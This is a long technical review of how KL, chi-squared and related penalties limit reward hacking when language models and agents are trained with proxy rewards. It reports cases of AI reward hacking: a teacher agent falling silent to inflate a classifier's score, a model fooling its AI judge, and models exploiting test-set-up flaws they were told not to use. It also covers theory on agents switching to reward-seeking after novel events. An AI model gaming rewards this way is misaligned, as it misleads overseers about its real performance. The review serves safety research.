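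In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated reward tails separately for 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses to each, and found that they ranged from light to heavy. However, they rescaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and called a tail heavy when many responses scored close to the maximum. Their results show that one setting may not suit every prompt, but are not evidence of the unlimited rewards in Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

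Light-tailed errors aren't enough to make a KL limit safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error in the proxy reward is light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward is unbounded, then weakening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit. But in 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, true reward fell under strong optimization. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent of true reward.

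Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward, yet optimization stops producing better outputs. True reward follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact except for outputs whose true reward is within one standard deviation of the mean, where its error has a standard deviation of 2. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from those outputs, so average true reward approaches 1, the most they can offer, as the required proxy score rises. (Kwa and colleagues say it approaches 0, which is incorrect.)

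Whether optimizing a proxy helps or harms also depends on the tail of its error and on how that error relates to true reward. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, where optimizing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. It proves that the tail of the error determines which form occurs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the usual assumption that error and true reward are independent. If the two jointly follow a bell curve and true reward varies more than the error, true reward keeps rising in proportion to the proxy score required for selection. In the paper's other example, large errors mostly occur when true reward is low. True reward then falls towards its minimum as the required score rises, and it falls faster when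 the error has a lighter tail.

A joint normal distribution cannot explain why true reward rises and then falls, because it makes the relationship between proxy and true reward the same at every proxy score. For true reward to start falling, that relationship must change among high-scoring outputs, which are rare in ordinary samples.

### Penalizing large ratios

A limit on chi-squared divergence, a stricter measure of distance than KL, can work more like a cap on the ratio of new to old probability. Chi-squared divergence is the average of that ratio over the new policy's actions, minus 1. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio instead, so large ratios increase it far less.

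Chi-squared divergence and the largest probability ratio are both closely related to the Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order. The Rényi divergence is KL at order 1 and ln(1 + chi-squared) at order 2, and it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio as the order goes to infinity. A quantilizer with q = e⁻¹⁰ has a divergence of 10 nats at every order, because all its outputs have the same ratio. With a limit of 10 nats, the highest chance of a one-in-a-million event is 76% at order 1, 15% at order 2, 3.2% at order 10 and 2.2% at infinite order.

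Chi-squared divergence also controls how much a proxy's errors can grow. If the proxy's root mean squared error is ε under the reference policy, then its average error under the new policy is at most

ε × √(1 + chi-squared).

Suppose the proxy is wrong by 1 on one output in a million and otherwise exact, so ε = 0.001. If a policy makes that output more likely until its KL divergence reaches 10 nats, its average error is 0.76 and its chi-squared divergence is about 580,000. A KL limit of 10 nats would allow this policy, but a chi-squared limit of, say, 100 would keep the average error to about 0.01.

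The ideal policy under a chi-squared penalty follows the same rule as InferenceTimePessimism. Hsu and colleagues note that its weights grow linearly with reward, rather than exponentially as they do under a KL penalty.

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that KL regularization is provably too weak to stop a model from exploiting errors in a reward learned from a fixed set of preferences. They change one line of a common method for training directly on preferences, to penalize a mixture of chi-squared and KL divergence. The resulting policy is guaranteed to perform nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. Without such a penalty, guarantees typically require the data to cover every policy that training might reach, which is much harder to achieve.

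Zhang and colleagues compared KL with higher-order Rényi penalties by training a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. They made the proxy reward heavy-tailed by raising its scores to a power of 6, 8 or 10, and used a stronger reward model to supply the "gold" score. With a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it mostly rose and levelled off. But all the runs used β = 1, and a Rényi penalty of these orders is never smaller than the KL penalty for the same policy. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the penalty being stronger, and a KL penalty with a larger β might provide it too.

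### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use chi-squared divergence to answer a basic question: when does a gain in proxy reward guarantee a gain in true reward? They assume that the two rewards have a correlation of r, above zero, under the reference policy. They count it as reward hacking if optimizing the proxy leaves true reward lower than the reference policy's. Their theorem bounds the change in true reward, measured in standard deviations under the reference policy:

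true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared)).

If the right-hand side is above zero, true reward must have improved. A developer who knows r can check this without measuring true reward.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every possible true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy and work out the worst case for each policy. This gives a stronger guarantee:

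true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × (chi-squared − proxy gain²)).

Both results apply to the language model with three possible answers, where the correlation is 0.88 and the reference policy's average true reward is 0.74.

| Policy | Chi-squared | True reward guaranteed by Laidlaw and colleagues | True reward guaranteed by Liu and colleagues | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the good answer | 1.04 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
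| Always the odd answer | 49 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The odd answer earns more proxy reward, but both guarantees favour the good one. They use no information about which answer is odd except that the reference policy rarely gives it.

For an agent that takes many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues measure KL divergence over the states and actions in its runs, not just over its choice of action in each state. Small changes in action can add up. A divergence of 0.01 nats at each of 1,000 steps comes to 10 nats, enough that a run with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy could happen 76% of the time. In their simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks almost identical to the reference policy but moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no limit on action probabilities alone can guarantee a gain in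 true reward.

They tested this in five settings. The traffic proxy rewarded average speed, and the unrestrained agent maximized it by blocking on-ramps so that cars on the highway moved freely. The glucose proxy gave more weight to the cost of insulin than to the patient's health. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method.

| Task | Reference policy | No limit | KL on actions | KL on states and actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
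|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Every kind of limit in the table did far better than no limit. In the glucose task, nearly all the further improvement came from including states, while in the tomato task most of it came from switching to chi-squared. A chatbot's whole response counts as a single action, so including states makes no difference there. Chi-squared's advantage for the chatbot was 0.13, less than the spread of 0.27 between runs with KL. In pandemic control, a KL penalty on states alone did best, at −10.24. The case for including states is therefore stronger than the case for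 chi-squared, at least in these experiments. Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to pick the best penalty strength, which designers usually can't do, although chi-squared did work well over a wider range of strengths.

Neither divergence can be calculated directly for the states an agent visits, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the reference policy's and use its output to estimate the ratio. The limit therefore depends on a learned estimate, which is likely to be least reliable for rare states. Liu and colleagues find that accurate estimates are crucial for robustness. Their method, which trains against the worst-case reward, had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in all five environments they tested.

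Both guarantees are also limited to policies that stay within what the reference policy sometimes does. Correlation under the reference policy does not constrain true reward in states that policy never visits, and Liu and colleagues point out that true reward there could be arbitrarily bad. The condition usually holds when the reference policy is a language model, because the model gives nearly every string some probability. But that probability can be so small that chi-squared divergence becomes enormous and the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

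## Does a KL budget hold when the reference policy is itself a trained model?

A KL budget keeps an agent near a reference policy that people trust. With language models, the reference is usually another network, trained to predict what people write. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that using such a reference can make the budget ineffective, because an agent can stay close to a very good imitator of trusted people and still do things those people would never do.

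One problem is that KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Two towns that are each within 10 miles of a third are within 20 miles of each other, but KL divergence gives no such bound. Suppose a company's operators never delete its backups, and a model trained to imitate them deletes the backups one time in 1,000. The operators' divergence from the model is only ln(1/0.999), or about 0.001 nats, so the model seems to be an excellent copy. Yet an agent that behaves exactly like the model has zero divergence from the model and infinite divergence from the operators. A budget of 7 nats, measured from the model, would let an agent delete the backups every time, since that requires a divergence of only ln(1,000), or about 6.9 nats.

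Imitation training averages its loss over what people do, so it barely corrects the small probabilities that the reference policy gives to things people never do. Trained quantilizers have the same problem. These small probabilities leave such actions open to the agent, and training for reward then pushes it to find the ones that score well.

### What an ideal imitator cannot rule out

The paper's main theorem is about an ideal imitator, so it bears on whether better imitation would solve the problem. The imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a method that considers every computer program that could have produced the people's behaviour. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs start with more weight. Programs that predict the data well gain weight, and the imitator's prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

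Let E be an event that has never happened before. One example in the paper is an action likely to send an email to the White House. The proof shows how much probability the imitator must assign to a sudden change of behaviour after E.

1. Take any program that predicts the people's actions. Write a second program that runs the first one until E happens, and from then on searches for actions that earn close to the highest possible proxy reward.
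2. The second program is longer by at most Δ bits. These bits describe the event E, the proxy reward, a target that tells the search when to stop, and the search code itself. The second program therefore starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.
3. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of earlier data can change the ratio of their weights.
4. The same is true for every program. When E happens, at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight is therefore on programs that predict near-optimal pursuit of the proxy reward.

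So the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The KL divergence of that policy from the imitator is at most Δ × ln 2 nats, however long the agent runs. (The printed theorem has Δ/ln 2, which is about twice as large, but the proof supports the smaller figure.)

Δ does not depend on how the trusted people behaved. Even if they behaved impeccably the whole time they were observed, an imitator that ruled out a change after E would be overconfident, because nobody has seen what they do in that situation. The agent can copy the imitator without using any of its KL budget until something simple and new happens, and then use all of it.

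The stricter measures of distance don't fix this weakness, which is different from the one that lets a rare event use up a KL budget. The reward-seeking policy never makes any sequence of actions more than 2^Δ times as likely as the imitator does, so a probability-ratio cap of 2^Δ would permit it too. Total variation distance, another common measure, is worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the proxy reward, even if the reference policy is the trusted people. A limit of 0.01 would let an agent move 1% of its probability to the highest-scoring action, even if the people would never take it. A KL limit would prevent this, because anything impossible for the reference policy stays impossible.

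More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that would still be new. A baby meets simple new events all the time, while an adult's new experiences take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. This may matter little in practice, because the proof relies on milestones such as "step number T has arrived". Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so the next simple milestone could lie far beyond the agent's lifetime. Cohen and colleagues are more persuasive when they point out that developers of self-driving cars keep running into new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

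### How much depends on the idealization

The theorem requires an imitator that averages over every possible program, as Solomonoff induction does, and no computer can do this. The theorem also requires that the agent be capable enough to find the reward-seeking policy and that near-maximal reward on the proxy be bad.

The bound also depends on the size of Δ. Cohen and colleagues describe the search code as small, with enough to implement a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if statements. But if Δ were 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 characters of text, the bound would be 693 nats. A budget of 10 or 20 nats per episode is far below that, so the theorem wouldn't show that such a budget fails. Over a million actions, though, 693 nats is less than 0.001 nats per action, so the theorem is most worrying for long-running agents whose budget grows with the length of the task.

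Real networks may also spread their probability over a much narrower range of actions than the ideal imitator does. For *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained networks to imitate experts at simulated robot tasks, such as opening a door with a robotic hand. The networks predicted a bell curve over possible movements. The curves should have been wide away from the demonstrations, but they collapsed almost to single points. This makes the KL penalty very large even for small differences in movement. If the agent's average movement differs from the imitator's by 0.1, this adds 0.5 nats when the imitator's standard deviation is 0.1, but 5,000 nats when it is 0.001.

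An overconfident imitator gives a tight limit, but the limit ties the agent to a bad guess about what the expert would do. Rudner and colleagues fixed this with a better-calibrated imitator, whose uncertainty grows away from the demonstrations, and their agents learned much better. But that uncertainty also creates the problem in the theorem, because it gives an agent room to misbehave in new situations.

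### The teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested whether any of this happens with a real language model by training an agent to play the teacher in a written conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a nearly state-of-the-art model at the time, wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference policy. A separate classifier scored how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's proxy reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

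The first attempt used a fixed KL penalty per token. Once an agent found a strategy with enough reward, the reward could outweigh the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. The next version therefore had a hard budget built into the network. At each token, the agent chose how much of its remaining budget to use, and the software mixed the agent's preferences with Mixtral's to match that amount.

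With a budget of 20 nats per episode, the agents learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing back, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. This raised the total reward because rewards are summed over the episode, and short exchanges leave room for more of them. For example, if an episode has room for five friendly exchanges of 50 tokens, each worth a full point, it yields about five points. Filling the same episode with empty 10-token exchanges worth half a point each would yield more than twelve points. The agents also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for still more replies.

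Most of the KL divergence from staying silent came in the first few replies. Mixtral predicts each turn from the transcript so far, and a transcript full of silence makes more silence likely. Suppose it gives the first empty turn a chance of 1 in 1,000, the second 1 in 20, the third 1 in 2 and every later one 99%. The first three use 6.9, 3.0 and 0.7 nats of the agent's KL budget, and the next hundred use only one nat in total. With a budget of 10 nats, the agents could not make the change of spacing or guarantee silence, but they used almost the whole budget trying to start the silence, with moderate success.

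Cohen and colleagues trained three agents with a KL budget of 20 nats and four with 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned far less reward than the others. That is defensible in a study of what strong optimization does, but it leaves only three agents at each budget.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the first of the two teachers named, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

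| Question | 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which teacher is better? | 11.3% | 15.3% | 17.7% |
| Which is more complex or unpredictable? | 4.0% | 29.0% | 14.3% |

GPT-3.5-turbo is a weak judge by current standards, but the differences are large and a silent teacher is easy to spot.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agents were probably more than 10 nats from the real people who produced the data, while staying within 10 nats of Mixtral. Always adopting a behaviour uses 10 nats if the behaviour has a chance of about 1 in 22,000 under the reference policy. They think it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to a student who says things like "I didn't want to bother you." This is a guess about the data. Mixtral may have learned from some blank templates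 and badly copied scripts, which would look much like a silent teacher.

The experiment also left one premise untested, as the paper acknowledges. The theorem requires policies that earn nearly the maximum reward to have short descriptions because they are near-optimal. Silence was simple and probably earned the most reward, but it wasn't simple because it was optimal. "Work out what earns the most reward and do it" is a short description even if the resulting actions are very complicated, and the experiment doesn't show that a KL budget relative to Mixtral would allow a policy like that. It also doesn't test the claim about training data, since every run used the same reference model.

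The conference version of *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) still describes systems as too weak to show the theorized failure precisely. Models have become much more capable since the experiment, but there seems to be no published replication with a newer one.

### Why the total matters

The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token (a lemma in *Sparse but Critical*, 2026). Dividing that sum by the number of tokens can hide a one-time switch in the agent's behavior. A switch that adds 14 nats to the sum adds 0.05 nats per token over 256 tokens but only 0.00014 over 100,000, although the agent behaves just as differently afterwards.

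Cohen and colleagues tested this by retraining their agents on episodes of 512 tokens instead of 256 with the same total budget, which halved the average budget per token. The 10-nat agents gave empty replies about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents gave them more often, although a smaller budget per token might be expected to keep behaviour closer to Mixtral's. Agents with 20 nats for 512 tokens also gave empty replies more often than those with 10 nats for 256 tokens, even though both budgets average about 0.04 nats per token.

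A model can also improve while its average divergence per token stays low. *e3* (2025) trained language models on Countdown, a number puzzle, with different limits on response length. Models trained with longer limits stayed closer to the base model at each token, yet became more accurate by chaining together more attempts and checks. *e3* raises the possibility that such models generalize better because they have deviated less. The silent teacher is a reason for caution, since a small divergence per token is weak evidence of how much the whole response has changed.

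Harmless changes of style also count toward a total KL budget, so a budget small enough to prevent a switch may leave a long-running agent almost no room to improve. Letting the budget grow with the length of the task gives the agent that room, but the budget eventually becomes large enough to allow the switch.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference policy, and they sum up the principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The remedy comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021).

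The imitator again keeps many models of the trusted person (the demonstrator) and weights them by how well they have predicted the data. It ranks them by weight and selects each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any selected model assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator for help with the remaining probability.

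Here is a small case with three models and three possible actions.

| | Wait | Reply | Delete the backups | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 30% | 0% | – |
| Model B | 60% | 30% | 10% | – |
| Model C | 80% | 20% | 0% | – |
| Plain average | 70% | 26.7% | 3.3% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 60% | 20% | 0% | 20% |

An agent could delete the backups every time within a KL budget of 3.4 nats if its reference policy were the plain average, but no finite budget would allow this with the pessimistic imitator as the reference.

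If α is less than δ times the initial weight of the correct model, then with probability at least 1 − δ the correct model is always in the set of models the imitator uses. As long as it is, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. The agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so an agent that stays within the KL budget relative to the imitator also stays within it relative to the demonstrator. This argument doesn't need the triangle inequality, which KL divergence doesn't satisfy. But the budget can still let an agent often take an action that the demonstrator takes one time in a million.

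Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator, without any reward-seeking agent, on a toy problem in which a travel agent has three clients who sometimes want restaurant recommendations. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. The imitator had 531,441 candidate models of the travel agent, and α was 10^−14. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client ever left.

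The theory guarantees much less than this. The probability of asking provably falls towards zero, because the sum of its cubes over all time is finite. But with the toy problem's numbers, the bound on that sum is about 2 × 10^50, which is too large to usefully limit the number of questions in any realistic run.

A practical version is harder to build. The correct model of the demonstrator must be among the candidates, which is rarely realistic when the demonstrator is a person, and choosing α requires an estimate of that model's initial weight. Nobody knows how to approximate the imitator at the scale of a language model. An ensemble of networks is an obvious substitute, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. In the table above, removing Model C would change little, but an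 ensemble of only Model B copies would allow the deletion.

They also accept that the method could hold back superhuman performance. A commenter on the LessWrong post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another said that judgements of outcomes can extend further than examples of behaviour, since someone might be glad to see malaria cured by steps they would never have taken. This is a real drawback, but the case for a KL limit rests on not trusting the reward in unfamiliar situations, which is where the second commenter wants to rely on it.

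Another reply compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. It suggested applying a KL penalty to summaries of a response as well as to its tokens. That might catch a long silence if the summarizing model also rated it as unusual.

### Newer methods

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, offer a relative of the pessimistic imitator that developers can actually run. It needs k models, of which at least s should be safe, though nobody has to know which ones. The algorithm picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It accepts the output with probability

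(average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it) / (average of all k).

If the algorithm rejects the output, it tries again, and after R failed attempts it gives no answer. Suppose one of three models has a 50% chance of producing a particular harmful output, and the other two each have a one-in-a-million chance. With s = 2, when the algorithm draws that output, it accepts it only about 6 times in a million. In general, the chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, however harm is defined.

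With s = 1 and R = 1, the algorithm returns each output with the lowest probability that any model gives it and otherwise abstains. This is the pessimistic imitator's rule applied to whole outputs, with a fixed set of models and no one to ask. But even harmless language models may overlap very little, because each phrases things differently. If the overlap is 1%, the algorithm still abstains 37% of the time after 100 attempts, and the bound on risk is 100 times as high as with one attempt. Kalai and colleagues ran experiments on synthetic distributions and image generation, and mostly leave ways to increase the overlap to future work.

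Other researchers have studied agents that ask for help, without using a KL budget. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) considers agents whose worst mistakes, such as crashing a car, cannot be made up for later.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the ideal imitator's open-mindedness as a safeguard. The agent predicts its rewards with a Solomonoff-style model. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the model allows for rewards as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, the model predicts more of them in familiar situations, but it cannot rule out a disaster when something simple and new happens. If the agent's expected reward falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over and can shut it down. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving −999 from then on is enough to trigger this, even if every other outcome earns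 the maximum.

They prove that if L is large enough, the agent's own optimization never brings about a given simple event before a mentor has done so. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the event's description, so an event that takes 100 bits to describe needs an L of at least 10^30, up to a constant factor. The agent learns to do at least about as well as its best mentor, and needs the mentors less and less often. But it avoids good surprises along with bad ones, and it might build a successor that lacks the safeguard. It also relies on Solomonoff induction, so nobody can run it yet.

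## What have KL penalties done in recent training of language models?

Developers who limit KL divergence mostly use a penalty, because it adds only one term to the reward or the training objective. Whether they use one now depends largely on where the reward comes from. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a penalty as typical for training from human feedback.

Developers are more divided over KL penalties when a verifier supplies the reward. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, omits the penalty by default. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) reports that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the developers of Kimi kept it to stabilize training. The argument for dropping it is that it slows learning and may not improve the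 result. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that the companies behind the leading closed models don't publish these details. The evidence on KL penalties therefore comes from open models, most of which are small.

### How training estimates the penalty

Calculating the KL divergence exactly would mean adding up terms for every possible response, so training estimates it from the responses the model actually writes. Let π be the probability of a token under the current policy, π₀ its probability under the reference policy, and r = π₀/π. Two common estimates for each token are

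K1 = −ln r

K3 = r − 1 − ln r.

K1 and K3 both average to the true KL divergence. In the example where the chance of the odd answer rises from 2% to 50%, K1 is 3.22 when the model gives the odd answer and −0.67 when it doesn't, while K3 is 2.26 and 0.29. Both average 1.27 nats, but many developers prefer K3 because it varies less and is never negative.

However, a KL estimate that is correct on average can still move the weights in the wrong direction. Changing the weights changes both the estimate for each response and how often the model writes that response. If developers subtract the estimate from the reward, training accounts only for the change in how often each response occurs. If they instead add it to the loss, the quantity that training reduces, standard software accounts only for the change in the estimate.

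*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared the four combinations by training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems.

| Estimate and position | What the average update does | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Reduces the KL divergence, as intended | Stable, with the best scores |
| K1 in the loss | Nothing, since it averages zero | Unstable at several values of β |
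| K3 in the reward | Moves in a wrong direction | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | Reduces the KL divergence with the two policies swapped | Stable, with somewhat lower scores |

GRPO made the last combination popular. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same result for it, that the update follows the divergence of the reference policy from the new one, which averages over what the reference policy does. This divergence restrains rare exploits much less than the usual KL penalty. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million exploit that earns a reward of 1, the best policy under the usual penalty with β = 0.1 uses the exploit 2.2% of the time. With the policies swapped and the same β, it uses the exploit about 90% of the time. Making all ordinary behaviour ten times rarer adds only ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to the swapped divergence, however rare the exploit was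 under the reference policy.

That calculation treats the whole response as one choice and assumes training finds the exploit, which it may never do. But it shows that the same β can restrain a model to very different degrees in different runs.

Shah and colleagues used a checker that compared the model's final answer with the correct one, so their experiments measure learning, not reward hacking. With one model and β = 0.05, K1 in the reward scored 6% higher than K3 in the loss on mathematics and 19% higher on physics, chemistry and biology questions, in relative terms. Larger values of β lowered the scores. Penalties helped most in asynchronous training, where the model learns from responses written by slightly older versions of itself. Asynchronous training was unstable without a penalty, and both of the stable combinations steadied it.

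### Reward hacking under a penalty

In March 2026, UK AISI published training runs with four open models: Olmo 7B and 32B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 120B. The models wrote programs, and automatic tests determined the reward. The researchers deliberately left flaws in the testing set-up, told the models about them and asked the models not to exploit them. The problems were so hard that the models solved fewer than 2% of them, so exploiting the flaws was by far the easiest way to earn reward.

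The researchers trained each of the four models with β at 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and all four learned to reward hack in most of these settings. A smaller penalty let the larger Olmo model learn to hack sooner, but even β = 0.02 was usually too weak to prevent hacking. The size of the reward helps explain why. Passing the tests earned 4 points, so at β = 0.02 a pass could offset 4/0.02 = 200 nats of divergence. A model needs only 13.8 nats to always use an exploit that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy. Training also rescales the rewards within each group, so 200 is only a rough figure. In a June follow-up, UK AISI found that the KL term made up only about 2–3% of the training loss at β = 0.02. The models' written reasoning also matched their behaviour less often under the higher penalty.

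These runs are a fairly hard test for a KL penalty. Telling the models about the flaws probably made hacking less unusual under the reference policy, and the models could earn little reward any other way. A much larger β might have prevented the hacking, though perhaps by preventing most learning.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) found a similar failure on a version of the Countdown number puzzle in which models write code. Its baselines were trained first on human examples and then against a verifier with a KL penalty. All of them hacked the reward more than 96% of the time. The paper's method, which adds feedback from a second network that judges the model's outputs, reduced the rate to 1%. The paper attributes the baselines' failure to the penalty acting on single tokens, when the properties that matter belong to whole outputs.

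That diagnosis is only partly right, because the divergences at each token add up to the divergence for the whole response. The problem is that an honest program and a hacked one can share most of their text, as the paper also points out. A few unusual tokens are enough to switch from one to the other, and they change the total divergence, and therefore the penalty, only slightly.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models in simulated systems of rules that contain loopholes. A KL penalty and two other common ways of restraining training each made only a marginal difference to how the models behaved. The models kept adapting towards a loophole as long as it still earned reward.

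### Where penalties helped

KL penalties do better when the reward comes from a learned model. Ackermann and colleagues trained small Qwen 2.5 models with no limit, with a KL penalty, and with their own method, gradient regularization. On AlpacaFarm, a set of everyday instructions, the reward came from a model trained on the preferences of GPT-4.1 Nano, which also judged the results. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the reward came from either fixed rules or another small language model acting as judge. The table shows the win rate against reference answers for AlpacaFarm and the share of correct answers for GSM8K.

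| Task and reward | Model size | Before training | No limit | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, fixed rules | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, fixed rules | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
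| GSM8K, AI judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, AI judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

On AlpacaFarm, models of all three sizes did better with a KL penalty than with no limit. The penalty made by far the biggest difference to the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained against an AI judge. Without a limit, that model learned to fool the judge, even though the judge had the correct answer, and almost stopped solving the problems. For the smaller model trained against a judge, the gain from a KL penalty was no larger than the variation between runs.

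With fixed rules, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 percentage points and had almost no effect on the larger one's. This fits developers' practice of dropping the penalty where the reward is hard to fool. The UK AISI runs show that a programmatic verifier isn't always hard to fool.

### Choosing beta

The weight on the KL penalty, β, matters as much as whether there is a penalty. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) varied β while training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize online posts. They used a stronger reward model to provide the "gold" score, which collapsed at β = 0.001. A larger β is safer, but the model explores less and has less chance to improve.

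Even a KL penalty with β = 0.01 gave only modest protection. The gold score peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. By the end of training, the model's summaries beat human ones in 21% of comparisons, up from 16% before training. The proxy's accuracy on the model's own responses had dropped towards chance (50%).

Ono and colleagues got more out of the same penalty by changing which responses the model learns from. Their method estimates how far the last layer of the reward model would have to change to put a given response on the other side of its group's average, which would reverse the direction in which GRPO-style training pushes it. For each response this distance is

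|its score − the group's average score| / (distance between its features and the group's average features),

where the features are the numbers that the reward model's last layer turns into a score. A response that differs greatly from the others but scores close to the average has a small distance, so a slight error in the reward model could make training push it the wrong way. The method gives such responses less weight, and sometimes reverses the push.

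With β = 0.01, the method raised the share of comparisons won from 21% to 60%. It performed best in five of six combinations of task and model. It still needed the KL penalty, because at β = 0.001 its gold score collapsed too. Ono and colleagues also chose the settings for every method by gold score, so they needed a good measure of true reward to get these results.

### Flatter peaks and moving references

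Gradient regularization limits something other than distance from a reference policy. The gradient measures how quickly average reward changes as the weights change. Training maximizes

average proxy reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. This steers training away from sharp peaks, where a small change in the weights would lose a lot of reward, and towards flat ones.

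Ackermann and colleagues argue that sharp peaks are often errors in the proxy. If two nearly identical answers have very different proxy scores, and true quality changes smoothly between them, at least one score must be wrong. Their proof assumes continuous actions, such as a robot's movements, so it doesn't apply directly to text. True quality can also change abruptly, since one changed digit can make correct arithmetic wrong. The experimental evidence is more convincing. The gradient grew when the model started to fool its judge.

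Gradient regularization estimates the effect of its extra term by calculating the gradient, moving the weights a tiny distance along it and calculating the gradient again. In one set of runs, this increased the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the responses took 7.4 seconds. Gradient regularization had the best score in every row of the table. The main risk is that it could lead the model to a flat region where the proxy is wrong about many similar answers.

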